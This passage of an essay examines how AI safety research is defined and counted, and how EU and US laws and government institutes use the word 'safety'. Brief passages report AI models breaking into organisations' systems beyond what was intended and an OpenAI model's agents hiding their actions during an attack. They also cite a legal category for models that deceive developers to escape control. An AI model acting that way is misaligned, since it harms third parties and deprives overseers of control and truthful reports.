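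An aim is also easy to claim. Harding and Kirk-Giannini come close to making this objection against the severity criterion. They point out that two papers could report similar experiments on current models, and only the one that connected its results to future systems would count, which they call gatekeeping. But their own criterion has a similar problem, because a paper that mentioned preventing harm would count while another reporting the same experiments without mentioning it would not. More researchers could honestly write the required paragraph, but that paragraph would still determine whether the paper counted. A stricter reviewer could ask, as with the corrected image labels, whether the aim had changed the work.

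One argument for defining AI safety research by its aim is that people define many other fields this way. Cancer research, for example, still counts as cancer research if it fails to cure anyone. Meeting this criterion doesn't show that a project makes anyone safer, but that is a problem only if people treat membership of the field as evidence of benefit, as in the "safetywashing" that Ren and colleagues warned about.

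The criterion also excludes some research. Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application, and a researcher designs a way to tell the applicant what she would have to change to get a different answer. The bank may owe her this explanation, but it doesn't necessarily prevent future harm, so the research may not count as safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also exclude much work on who may legitimately hold power over AI, and work on using AI to improve people's lives.

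Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a wider field wouldn't have to neglect catastrophes. Work on them would lose only its *automatic* priority, and would still come first if it were the best way to reduce harm, though they suspect it isn't. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% would disagree, and would rank the same projects first under either criterion. Defining AI safety can't settle that disagreement, which is about how likely the catastrophe is and whether research can prevent it.

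It is harder to find anyone who holds a strict method criterion. Harding and Kirk-Giannini infer it from authors who describe AI safety as continuous with safety engineering, but they accept that some of these authors only want AI developers to learn from engineers. An engineer can recommend hazard analysis to everyone without believing that a philosopher's paper falls outside AI safety.

### ETO's rules

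The Observatory (ETO) needed a definition that its staff could apply to each article. It defines AI safety research as work focused on making sure that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. A system that does well in the laboratory may encounter different data after release, or people trying to make it fail.

The rules include research on unwanted bias, explaining what a system does, making it follow human intentions, and monitoring it. They also include testing systems where people use them, training users, and improving developers' practices. Much of engineers' process and assurance work would therefore count as safety research.

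General improvements in accuracy don't count, even though a more accurate system is often more robust, because ETO requires a direct connection to safe performance in use. For the same reason, an article arguing that one ethical theory is better than another probably doesn't count, but one on how to make an AI system follow that theory probably does. The rules also usually exclude research agendas, most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, and the use of AI to solve existing safety problems in other fields, such as detecting intruders in computer networks. Public policy research is "less likely" to count, because it is generally about changing other people's incentives rather than how to build or use a safer system.

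ETO's definition covers discrimination because it depends on what developers intend. Developers often don't say exactly what a system is for, so ETO assumes that they don't intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn, such as a self-driving car killing people or a credit-scoring system discriminating illegally by race. ETO can therefore count research on preventing either as safety research without a list of harms.

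Because it relies on intended functions, the definition treats reliability as safety. Research that helped a film recommender cope with misspelled titles would seem to qualify as safety research, even though a bad film recommendation hurts nobody.

Some of ETO's exclusions also make its definition an odd description of the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with helping to set the field's early technical agenda, but ETO would probably exclude it because it is a research agenda. ETO would also exclude its own statistics, because it doesn't count studies of safety research as safety research.

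### How the classifier learned the definition

The underlying database holds more than 280 million scholarly articles, so ETO trained a program to pick out the ones about AI safety. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as relevant to AI safety or not. Other researchers independently marked 256 of the same articles using the same written definition, and the two sets of answers agreed 75% of the time.

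The team then wrote 83 rough rules for guessing whether an article was about safety. Most used particular words in the title or abstract, or where and when the article appeared. Together the rules produced provisional labels, some of them wrong, for a collection that included 15,000 articles nobody had labeled. A statistical model learned from those provisional labels.

ETO compared the model's labels with those of its staff. Of the articles the model labeled as safety research, 73.1% were safety research, and the model found 79.8% of all the safety articles. If it labels 1,000 articles as safety research, about 731 of them belong and it has missed about 185 others, so the correct total is about 916. The count is only 9% too high because the two kinds of error partly cancel out.

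The error may be larger in the published totals than in this check, because false positives usually make up more of what a classifier finds when its target is rarer. ETO's scores imply that about 30% of the articles in the check were about safety, compared with a few per cent of AI research as a whole. ETO calls its figures estimates.

### Six projects under four criteria

Five hypothetical projects make the differences between the criteria easier to see. A team publishes a benchmark that counts how many exam questions a model gets right. A hospital records how often its diagnostic model misses sepsis in real patients. The makers of a dataset write down who appears in it and how they labelled it. An auditor tests hiring software for racial bias. A policy researcher proposes requiring companies to get a government licence for the largest training runs.

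The sixth project is real. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found.

| Project | Aim | Severity | Method | Real conditions (ETO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General accuracy benchmark | No | No | No | No |
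| Test of a deployed medical model | Yes | No | Yes, if it starts from a hazard | Yes |
| Dataset documentation | If its purpose is to prevent harm | No | If it addresses a hazard | If it directly affects how the system behaves |
| Bias audit | Yes | No | If discrimination counts as a harm | Yes |
| Licensing proposal | Yes | If it targets catastrophes | No | Probably not |
| AI-written security proofs | If they protect against harm from AI | If they protect against catastrophic attacks by AI | No | No |

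No project clearly meets all four criteria, and only the benchmark meets none. The severity criterion and ETO's rules lead to nearly opposite results. A funder who cared only about catastrophes might pay for the licensing proposal but would reject the hospital's test and the bias audit, while a funder who followed ETO's rules would probably reject the proposal and pay for the other two. Process and assurance work does well under every criterion except severity.

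The security proofs are the hardest case. Mathematical proof is an established engineering technique, but the method criterion requires applying it to AI, and here AI is the tool. The bugs are in ordinary software and would exist without language models. ETO excludes this kind of work for much the same reason.

However, those bugs are more dangerous now that AI models are good at hacking. In the 2026 security tests, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. If the proofs are meant to leave such models fewer ways to break in, they are aimed at harm from AI. The proofs would be the same if they were meant only to save programmers' time, so a reader can't tell from the proofs whether they are safety research.

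Research like the hospital's test may be the scarcest kind. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 4% of the corporate papers it reviewed, and 6% of the academic ones, addressed high-stakes topics such as misinformation, persuasion, and medical and financial uses. It also found that only academics were still studying ethics and bias.

### What the choice does to the numbers

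Safety research makes up 2% of AI research, according to the latest overall figure from ETO. That figure covers about 45,000 English-language articles from 2018 to 2023. Safety research grew by 312% in that period, but its share stayed small because AI research as a whole was growing too.

Newer data, for 2019 to 2024, suggest that safety makes up a slightly higher share of AI research. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with at least one author at an American organisation and says these are 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine and puts them at roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. Safety's share would then be a little under 3%, though these numbers are rounded.

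A narrower definition gives a lower figure for the same years. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. A language model sorted each paper into one of four classes based on its title and abstract. The "AI safety" class covered risks from frontier AI and from models that don't do what people intend. The other three classes were fairness and ethics; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; and general capabilities. The bias audit would therefore not have counted as safety, and the hospital's test probably wouldn't have either.

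From 2019 to 2024, 585 of 31,566 papers (1.9%) met this definition. The comparison with ETO isn't exact, because these papers come from three selective conferences, which are a small and unusual part of AI research. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, so an average that ends in 2023 or 2024 is a poor guide to current research.

The smallest count, 383 papers, comes from *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025). It is a systematic review, in which researchers search for papers and discard the ones that don't meet criteria set in advance. In November 2023, the researchers searched two large databases for papers on AI whose titles, abstracts or keywords contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666, and added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They then removed papers that weren't mainly about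 AI, didn't give the need for safe AI as a motivation, or dealt with only one application. The last criterion would probably have excluded the hospital's test.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted 383 papers by the risk each one addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that makes mistakes when some of its training labels are wrong. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, and included the few papers on existential risk. They conclude that AI safety is much broader than its reputation suggests and is a natural extension of older safety engineering.

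Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's result depends partly on how they searched. In statistics, a "robust" method is one that a few bad data points don't throw off, so a search for "robust" is bound to find papers about noise and outliers. Much of the writing on existential risk appears on forums such as LessWrong, which they acknowledge their review didn't cover. They do show that hundreds of peer-reviewed papers present everyday failures as safety problems, so the field isn't only about extinction. But their review isn't enough to establish how large each part of the field is.

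### Are safety and ethics separate fields?

Under the aim criterion, research on bias and research on runaway AI belong to one field. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) looked at who writes papers with whom to try to determine whether the two areas function as one field.

The researchers started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to check the matches, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords and pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, while 9.5% were mixed. They classified authors in the same way, by their papers, and mapped collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two.

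Roytburg and Miller describe a schism between types of authors. Their main finding is that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors of the same type, when about half would have been if authors had paired up at random.

But 51% of the authors on the map were mixed, meaning they had published on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller also report the share of same-type collaborations for safety authors (73.5%) and for ethics authors (68.2%). The three percentages fit together exactly if the calculation leaves out every collaboration that involves a mixed author. The 83.1% therefore seems to describe only people who had stuck to one subject, who would naturally work mostly with others like them. Because half the regular authors on the map have worked on both subjects, the divide doesn't look much like a schism.

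Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few people. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics authors. But the figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, so most of this concentration has nothing to do with safety and ethics. A few prolific people hold together most networks of co-authors. Roytburg and Miller's better evidence is that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels, which is a real but modest gap.

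*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the content of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Ethics papers more often discussed injustice, facial recognition and people's ability to challenge a decision, while safety papers more often discussed catastrophes, attacks on models and technical faults. Both discussed opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Their language has become more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound the same.

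For the comparison, the researchers classified papers from two conferences on ethics and fairness as ethics papers. Safety has no equivalent conference, so they took the 383 papers from their earlier review and added work from 35 laboratories and some individual researchers, after removing papers that didn't focus on safety. Much of the boundary therefore follows decisions that conference organisers and employers had already made. The same bias audit could count as ethics or safety depending on where its author worked and where she submitted it.

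### Money and influence

The boundary of AI safety research matters most to people who depend on those on the other side of it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundary affects what researchers read, whom they work with, and whom politicians treat as experts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the conflict between safety and ethics as a struggle over scarce resources, including funding and public attention.

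The arguments in that struggle make sense only if the two sides share a budget. Critics of research on existential risk say that it diverts money and talent from helping people whom AI is harming now. Critics of ethics research say that its recommendations are often too vague for engineers to act on. Roytburg and Miller discuss both complaints, neither of which is about the meaning of "safety".

A single funder can have a lot of influence over what counts as safety research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found 120 papers that credited Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker that has since become Coefficient Giving, while the next two philanthropic funders were credited in 10 and 8. Still, most researchers in the field don't depend on specialist money. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, 150 were linked to a safety organisation or funder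 on the study's list, compared with five out of nine in 2019. Most of the growth has come from outside these groups, so specialist funders now have less say over what safety research is than they once did.

People also use estimates of the field's size to argue about priorities. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* said ETO's 2% figure raised questions about public and private priorities. But a share of articles doesn't show how much research would be enough, and a wider definition of safety would raise that share without any new research. Headcounts also depend on what is included. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* relied on guesses about what fraction of the staff at some organisations worked on safety. After a reader asked why its list of non-technical groups included Google DeepMind but not Anthropic or OpenAI, its author agreed to add more companies.

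A technique's success can also reduce the amount of work counted as safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as safety research and is now an ordinary way to make chatbots useful. *A genealogy of AI safety* describes it as having "won and dissolved into mainstream ML". If people stop counting a technique as safety research once every company uses it, the field's measured share could fall while its influence on products grows.

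Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI companies to merge their ethics and safety teams, and want funders to consider projects that don't mention catastrophe. Merging the teams would not create more money, so the merged team's leader would still have to choose between a bias audit and a test for dangerous capabilities. The advice to funders is easier to follow. A funder can name the harms it wants to reduce and ask each applicant how the project would reduce them. The hospital and the policy researcher could then both apply without having to prove that they work in AI safety.

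## What do laws and government institutes put under the safety label?

Unlike a funder's definition of AI safety, a legislature's binds other people, determining which companies have to do extra work and which harms they must look for. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, uses "safety" in almost the old engineering sense and protects people's rights under a separate heading. American laws on frontier AI mostly apply the word to catastrophes. Several government institutes that had "safety" in their names have removed it.

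### How the AI Act borrows from product safety

EU law sets general safety requirements for products such as lifts and medical devices. The company selling the product assesses it against these requirements, writes up the evidence and attaches a CE mark. Authorities can later order the product off the market. The AI Act applies this procedure to AI systems it classes as high-risk.

The Act classes some systems as high-risk because they are used for purposes it lists, including hiring, credit scoring and policing. Others are high-risk because they are a "safety component" of a product that already needs outside approval. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* revised the definition of that term. A part now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

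Under EU rules, a camera and neural network that stop a lift's doors from closing on a child are a safety component. A program that predicts where people are waiting, to shorten queues, has no safety function, because the EU excludes systems that only improve performance or convenience. But the program still counts as a safety component if a fault in it could move the lift with its doors open. This failure condition matters because the manufacturer determines a system's intended purpose and could describe a protective feature as a convenience. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the changes, likewise says that features that merely assist users are exempt from the high-risk duties only if their failure poses no risk to health or safety.

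The network in a car's automatic brake fits this definition, but most of the Act does not apply to it directly. For cars and aircraft, the EU leaves the details to each sector's own law, and the European Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for those sectors. In 2026 the EU did the same for machinery and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The maker of a factory robot may therefore do much the same risk assessment as before, but under machinery law rather than an AI law.

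### Duties about process

A company that sells hiring software in the EU will have four main duties under the Act:

- Risk management: identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
- Data governance: use data that represent the people the software will assess, and check them for bias.
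- Documentation: describe the system, its development and its tests in enough detail for an authority to assess it.
- Quality management: have written procedures for design, testing, data and responsibility within the company.

Nearly all of these requirements concern how the company works. The Act comes closest to requiring a result when it calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, but it gives no figure. The company also assesses its own hiring software before selling it. Of the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve outside assessment bodies.

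A harmonised standard supplies the missing detail. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write one, then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A company can use another method but must show that it is good enough. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes the purpose of such standards as translating legal requirements into "concrete processes and workflows".

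This presumption is about legal compliance, and engineers would want more before calling a system safe. Habli and colleagues described a gap between following a process and achieving an acceptable failure rate. The EU's procedure makes the authorities responsible for pointing out that gap but doesn't close it.

The standards are late, which is one of the EU's main reasons for postponing the duties. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the 2026 law set the new dates. Duties for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, and those for AI in products start on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027.

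Products already on sale get further relief. If a company lawfully sells one copy of its hiring software before the deadline, it can generally go on selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant design change, when all the duties apply. This spares companies from reassessing old products but gives them a reason to put off a redesign that would make the software fairer.

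### Can product-safety law protect rights?

The legal scholars Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit object that tools built for product safety are poorly suited to protecting fundamental rights. Whether a decision violates someone's rights often depends on the reasons for it, while a lift door that crushes a hand is dangerous in any building.

Suppose software that scores a fitness test passes 40% of male applicants and 32% of female applicants. EU discrimination law can allow a rule that disadvantages women if the rule serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. This eight-percentage-point difference might therefore be lawful at a fire service and unlawful at an insurance office. A technical standard can require the developer to measure the difference, but it can't set one acceptable figure for both employers. It is also doubtful that standards committees, whose members are mostly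 technical experts and company staff, should make that judgement for everyone.

The best argument for using product-safety law anyway is that rights law is usually enforced only after the harm, and only if the victim complains. A rejected applicant may never learn that software scored her, let alone why. Under the AI Act, the company has to check for bias before it sells the software and keep records that an authority can inspect. Checking for bias may require sensitive data, since comparing rejection rates by race requires knowing applicants' race. The Act lets makers of high-risk systems use such data under strict conditions, and the 2026 law extends that permission to makers of other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

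Product-safety methods can also work well when a rights violation is easy to identify. The same amendment bans the sale of AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans the sale of general image generators that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. Safeguards such as filters or refusal training are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Engineers can test this, as they test safeguards on other products.

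Almada and Petit's objection is strongest where a court has to decide whether unequal treatment is justified. Companies can use product-safety methods to find unequal treatment, but a court still has to judge it. The danger is that a company will treat the presumption of conformity as settling both whether unequal treatment exists and whether it is justified.

### Rules for frontier AI

The AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce that risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do so in its chapter on safety and security.

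A company that signs the chapter writes a framework for managing risk. For each model, it must consider at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. It tests the model, adds protections, and promises to go ahead only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. It also sends a report to the EU's AI Office. The chapter mainly requires a process, and although it sets a condition on the outcome, the company defines what "acceptable" means. The European Union says companies can rely on the code to show that they comply, but they are not presumed to comply because they follow it.

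California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. While it was still a bill, Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as one of three state proposals that focused more on transparency, and less on liability, than an earlier Californian bill. The law sets no minimum standard for how developers assess and reduce risks. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, so a company can lower its risk of a fine by promising less.

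A published framework does, however, give researchers and rivals something to criticise, and a company embarrassed by the criticism may improve it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points to signs of a consensus on this approach among people writing rules for frontier AI.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of state laws with a federal draft, notes that the state laws require the harm to come from a single incident. A chatbot that contributed to sixty separate deaths over a year wouldn't meet that definition, and neither would biased hiring, however many people it affected.

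The rule on incidents is similarly narrow. Most incidents count only if someone is hurt, with an exception for a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk. Nobody was injured when Claude models broke into real companies' systems during the 2026 security tests, so those events would probably not have to be reported unless the models had also deceived Anthropic. An OpenAI model's attack on the machine-learning company Hugging Face that summer is a closer case, because its agents took steps to hide what they were doing. A regulator that hears only about injuries will not learn of most near misses.

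### The three bills in Congress

By December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found the same basic structure in all three. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would arrange evaluations of advanced models, the government could block dangerous ones, and states could keep stronger laws.

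The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. As introduced in July, it would have required model cards (short documents describing a model), risk management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It covered only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and would have barred states from adding their own duties in several areas. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan's revision in November made the federal rules a minimum that states could add to, although the full text had not yet appeared.

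The revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards. Companies would disclose their process and let outsiders check it. The regulator could block a model, but without a standard it would have to decide each time how much risk was too much.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the checking. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime, and think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Whether such a licence requires a safe outcome depends on what the company must show to get it. A driving licence, for example, could require a test of how someone drives, or only proof of forty hours of lessons.

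The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards requiring an outcome. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them, and the models would have to meet government standards. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This liability depends on what happened, so a company whose model broke into a stranger's computers could owe damages even if its safety paperwork was in order.

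Another provision would let the government require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. These requirements would restrict development before anyone can measure an outcome.

The bill's supporters also talk about process. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Celeste Maloy, the bill's one Republican sponsor, says companies should be able to show "they've done their homework". The government would first have to write the standards, which could consist largely of required procedures.

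| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it mainly requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | A process |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | In use, voluntary | A process, reported to the regulator, with a risk limit that the company sets |
| SB 53 | In force | Disclosure of a process, and keeping to it |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill under revision | Disclosure of a process, with outside checks |
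| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | An outcome that the government defines, plus limits on development |

The more demanding proposals would also take effect later. Companies are already following SB 53, which is weaker, while most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. The exception is the power to halt a model in an emergency, which would begin almost at once. If Congress passed the act in February 2027, its main provisions would take effect in August 2028, the same month as the EU's rules for AI in products.

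### What governments meant by "AI safety"

The institutes that might enforce or inform such laws date from late 2023, when government interest in AI safety surged. Deepak P., a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, complained soon afterwards that governments had not made clear what they meant by the term. In *AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic* (2024), he distinguishes several possible meanings. "AI safety" could mean that software works as expected, which is ordinary quality control, that hackers can't make it misbehave, or that it does nothing undesirable that people can see.

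He worries most about the last of these. If hiring software rejects a woman because of her sex and gives no reason, she has been harmed, but she and everyone else may fail to notice. A government that looks only for visible harm could call that software safe. Deepak P. therefore asks whether safety includes transparency, and describes three kinds: publishing the code and training data, stating the goals the system pursues, and explaining each decision. The American executive order of October 2023, which President Trump has since revoked, required developers to share safety results with the government, which does not fall under any of the three kinds.

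SB 53 requires companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, so a reader can learn a lot about a developer's procedures and still not know why its model rejected someone.

His claim that the enthusiasm for AI safety changed the AI Act is less convincing. He notes that the 2021 draft mostly discussed the safety of people, while a European Parliament press release from December 2023 referred to ensuring that AI "is safe". But one press release is weak evidence about a long law, and the sentence he quotes also mentions fundamental rights and democracy. The 2026 amendment keeps the 2021 draft's definition of a safety component almost word for word and still lists "health, safety and fundamental rights" as separate things to protect.

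He is more persuasive about the institutes. The founding paper of the UK's AI Safety Institute warned that AI could concentrate unaccountable power in a few hands, but he found almost nothing in the practical plans of such initiatives to address concerns like that. Later events partly support his criticism.

### The institutes change their names

The UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* noted at the time, the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The international network followed with its new name about measurement, evaluation and science. Their official statements show what else changed:

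| Body | Stated remit before | Stated remit after |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Test advanced AI for dangerous capabilities, effects on society, weak safeguards and loss of control | Focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse; no focus on bias or free speech |
| US institute | Advance the science of AI safety, covering national security, public safety and individual rights | Develop voluntary standards, test for national-security risks, assess foreign AI, and oppose burdensome foreign rules |
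| International network | Research risks, develop common tests, agree on how to interpret them, and include more countries | Improve the measurement and evaluation of advanced AI |

Both national institutes kept their central activity, testing powerful models for dangerous abilities. When the British technology secretary announced the new name, he said the institute's work would not change. The House of Commons Library's *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) still describes the institute's primary role as testing new models before and after release. The institute also continued to fund research on keeping AI systems under control.

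The main loss was attention to individual rights. The UK ruled out a focus on bias, and the American body's new remit no longer mentions rights. The UK added work on crime instead, and the US added the competitiveness of its companies. Haslam's "concept creep" describes words for harm whose meanings broaden, but these governments narrowed the range of harms and then dropped the word "safety" as well.

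Renaming an institute doesn't determine how much power it has. CAISI's name has not included "safety" since 2025, but under the SAFE AI Act it could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, a power that no institute with "safety" in its name has had.

The international network's new name is arguably more accurate, because measuring a model doesn't make it safer. But the network had also planned to work on interpreting test results, and its first guidance under the new name doesn't cover interpretation. If later guidance doesn't either, the governments will have a common way to measure models without agreeing on which results should worry them.

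British law has not covered what the institute left out. According to Rough, the government promised in 2024 to regulate the most powerful models but has not introduced a bill to do so. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, mainly for harm from illegal AI-generated content, but they had not made any by October.

### Where safety ends and security begins

The British government's definition of AI safety covers harm "whether accidental or deliberate", although the UK's change from "safety" to "security" suggests that these are different subjects. *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, a paper by three computer scientists at Ohio State University, proposes dividing them by intent. AI safety would mean avoiding unintended harm, and AI security would mean resisting deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operation.

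They argue that the two problems need different tools, and give the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a number calculated from the message, so that the receiver can detect random errors. A checksum doesn't protect against a forger, who can change the message and calculate a new checksum. Protecting against forgery requires a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, an engineer who tests a brake on ordinary roads learns little about how it will perform against someone trying to fool its camera, because that person will look for the cases the testers missed.

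Many failures involve both safety and security. If a hacker takes over a self-driving car and crashes it, a security failure has caused a safety failure. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* also describes the reverse, in which an accidental flaw, such as a model's excessive trust in its instructions, gives an attacker a way in.

Misuse is harder to classify as safety or security. If a man asks an unprotected chatbot how to make a poison and it tells him, he intends harm, but he hasn't attacked the chatbot, which worked as built. The three researchers accept that misuse often falls where the two categories overlap. Under the EU's code, training the chatbot to refuse him is a "safety" measure, and "security" mostly means stopping people from stealing the model. The UK's institute puts the same danger under "security". A company that reports its security spending to both governments would need to check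 how each one defines the term.

During the 2026 hacking tests, Claude models entered the systems of companies that Anthropic had not meant them to reach. This was a security breach for those companies and an accident for Anthropic. The difference matters for deciding who should investigate and whether anyone committed a crime, but it matters less for prevention, since isolating the test environment would have prevented the event either way.

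## Does safety work make systems safer?

Most rules on AI require companies to follow a process, on the assumption that the process will prevent harm. Researchers in older fields have occasionally tested that assumption, with mixed results. Random safety inspections in California reduced injuries. A surgical checklist appeared to save many lives in its first trial, but few if any when Ontario introduced it across the province. A British safety case that took nearly four years to write did not identify the risk of the fire that destroyed one of the aircraft it covered.

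### Safety work and the safety of work

Organisations do many things in the name of safety, from inductions to audits. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, define "safety work" as activities whose primary purpose is to manage safety. They distinguish it from the "safety of work", which is the prevention of injury. Safety work is something an organisation does, and the safety of work is a result it may or may not get. Their model has four kinds of safety work:

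- Social safety work affirms that people value safety. For example, a meeting might open with a "safety moment", in which someone tells a story about an accident.
- Demonstrated safety work shows outsiders that the organisation is safe. A contractor might write a method statement because the client will ask for one.
- Administrative safety work sets up and follows rules, as when staff keep a risk register up to date.
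- Physical safety work changes the workplace, for instance by putting a guard over a blade.

Physical safety work affects the danger directly. In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, Provan and Rae (2020) told a forum of workplace inspectors that the other kinds can help only through a chain of steps. For example, an induction has to change what a worker knows, which has to change how she acts, which has to make an injury less likely. Provan and Rae are sure that such chains sometimes work, but say there is very little specific evidence of when they do. One of their examples is a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic weedkiller. The document can't make the spraying safer if the worker doesn't read it.

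Rae and Provan argue that safety work is primarily a performance, and that organisations may need it even when it prevents no injuries. A company that couldn't convince clients and regulators that it was doing enough would have to stop operating. Regulators add to the demand because they can't watch most work directly, and paperwork is easier to inspect. Even a company that wants to inspect its own crew repairing a roadside water pipe has to phone the supervisor to find out where the crew is, so the crew knows that someone is coming.

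*Smoke Screen Safety*, a critical blog post, argues that safety is about helping people tackle risk, not about any of the four categories. This is a disagreement about what good safety work consists of. Helping people tackle risk is also an activity, and it is still an open question whether fewer people get hurt as a result.

For *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) interviewed 12 safety professionals every month for six months, and a researcher observed their work for more than 240 hours. The professionals concentrated on social, demonstrated and administrative work, and often couldn't state an objective for a task. The study found an absence of work aimed at reducing risks to workers. The sample was small, and the study didn't measure injuries. Engineers and line managers may have been making the physical changes, in which case the workplaces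 could still have been getting safer. But an organisation that judged its safety by its safety department's activity would have learned little about the risks to its workers.

### Checks that reassure people whatever the facts are

Useless safety work wastes money and can make people less careful. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for a safety activity that gives people more confidence than its findings justify. They found examples in the history of four well-known failures.

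In January 2013, batteries failed on two Boeing 787s, one of which was parked and one in flight. The batteries' manufacturer had scanned every one for debris and wrinkled windings, and rejected fewer than 1% after inspection. Investigators later found that the scanners' settings were too coarse to show either defect. Suppose that such a scan passes 99% of batteries, sound or faulty. Someone who was 90% sure that a battery was sound before the scan should be exactly as sure afterwards:

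0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.9.

If the scan had passed only 20% of the faulty batteries, the same calculation would give about 98%. The paperwork for a passed battery could look identical in both cases.

People can also misinterpret the results of a good test. Before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, its crew tested the cement seal in the well by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe. A rise in pressure would mean the seal was leaking. The pressure rose in all three tests, but the crew attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which the surrounding fluid was squeezing the pipe. They then ran a revised test on a different pipe, where the pressure stayed low, and accepted that result even though the pressure in the drill pipe was still high.

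In Australia, safety work made officials forget a danger they already knew about. The government was paying for home insulation in 2009, and its staff had discussed the installers' lack of training. They then held a series of risk workshops, but the resulting risk register omitted training and workplace safety. Four installers died. Rae and Alexander call this kind of forgetting "retrograde probative amnesia".

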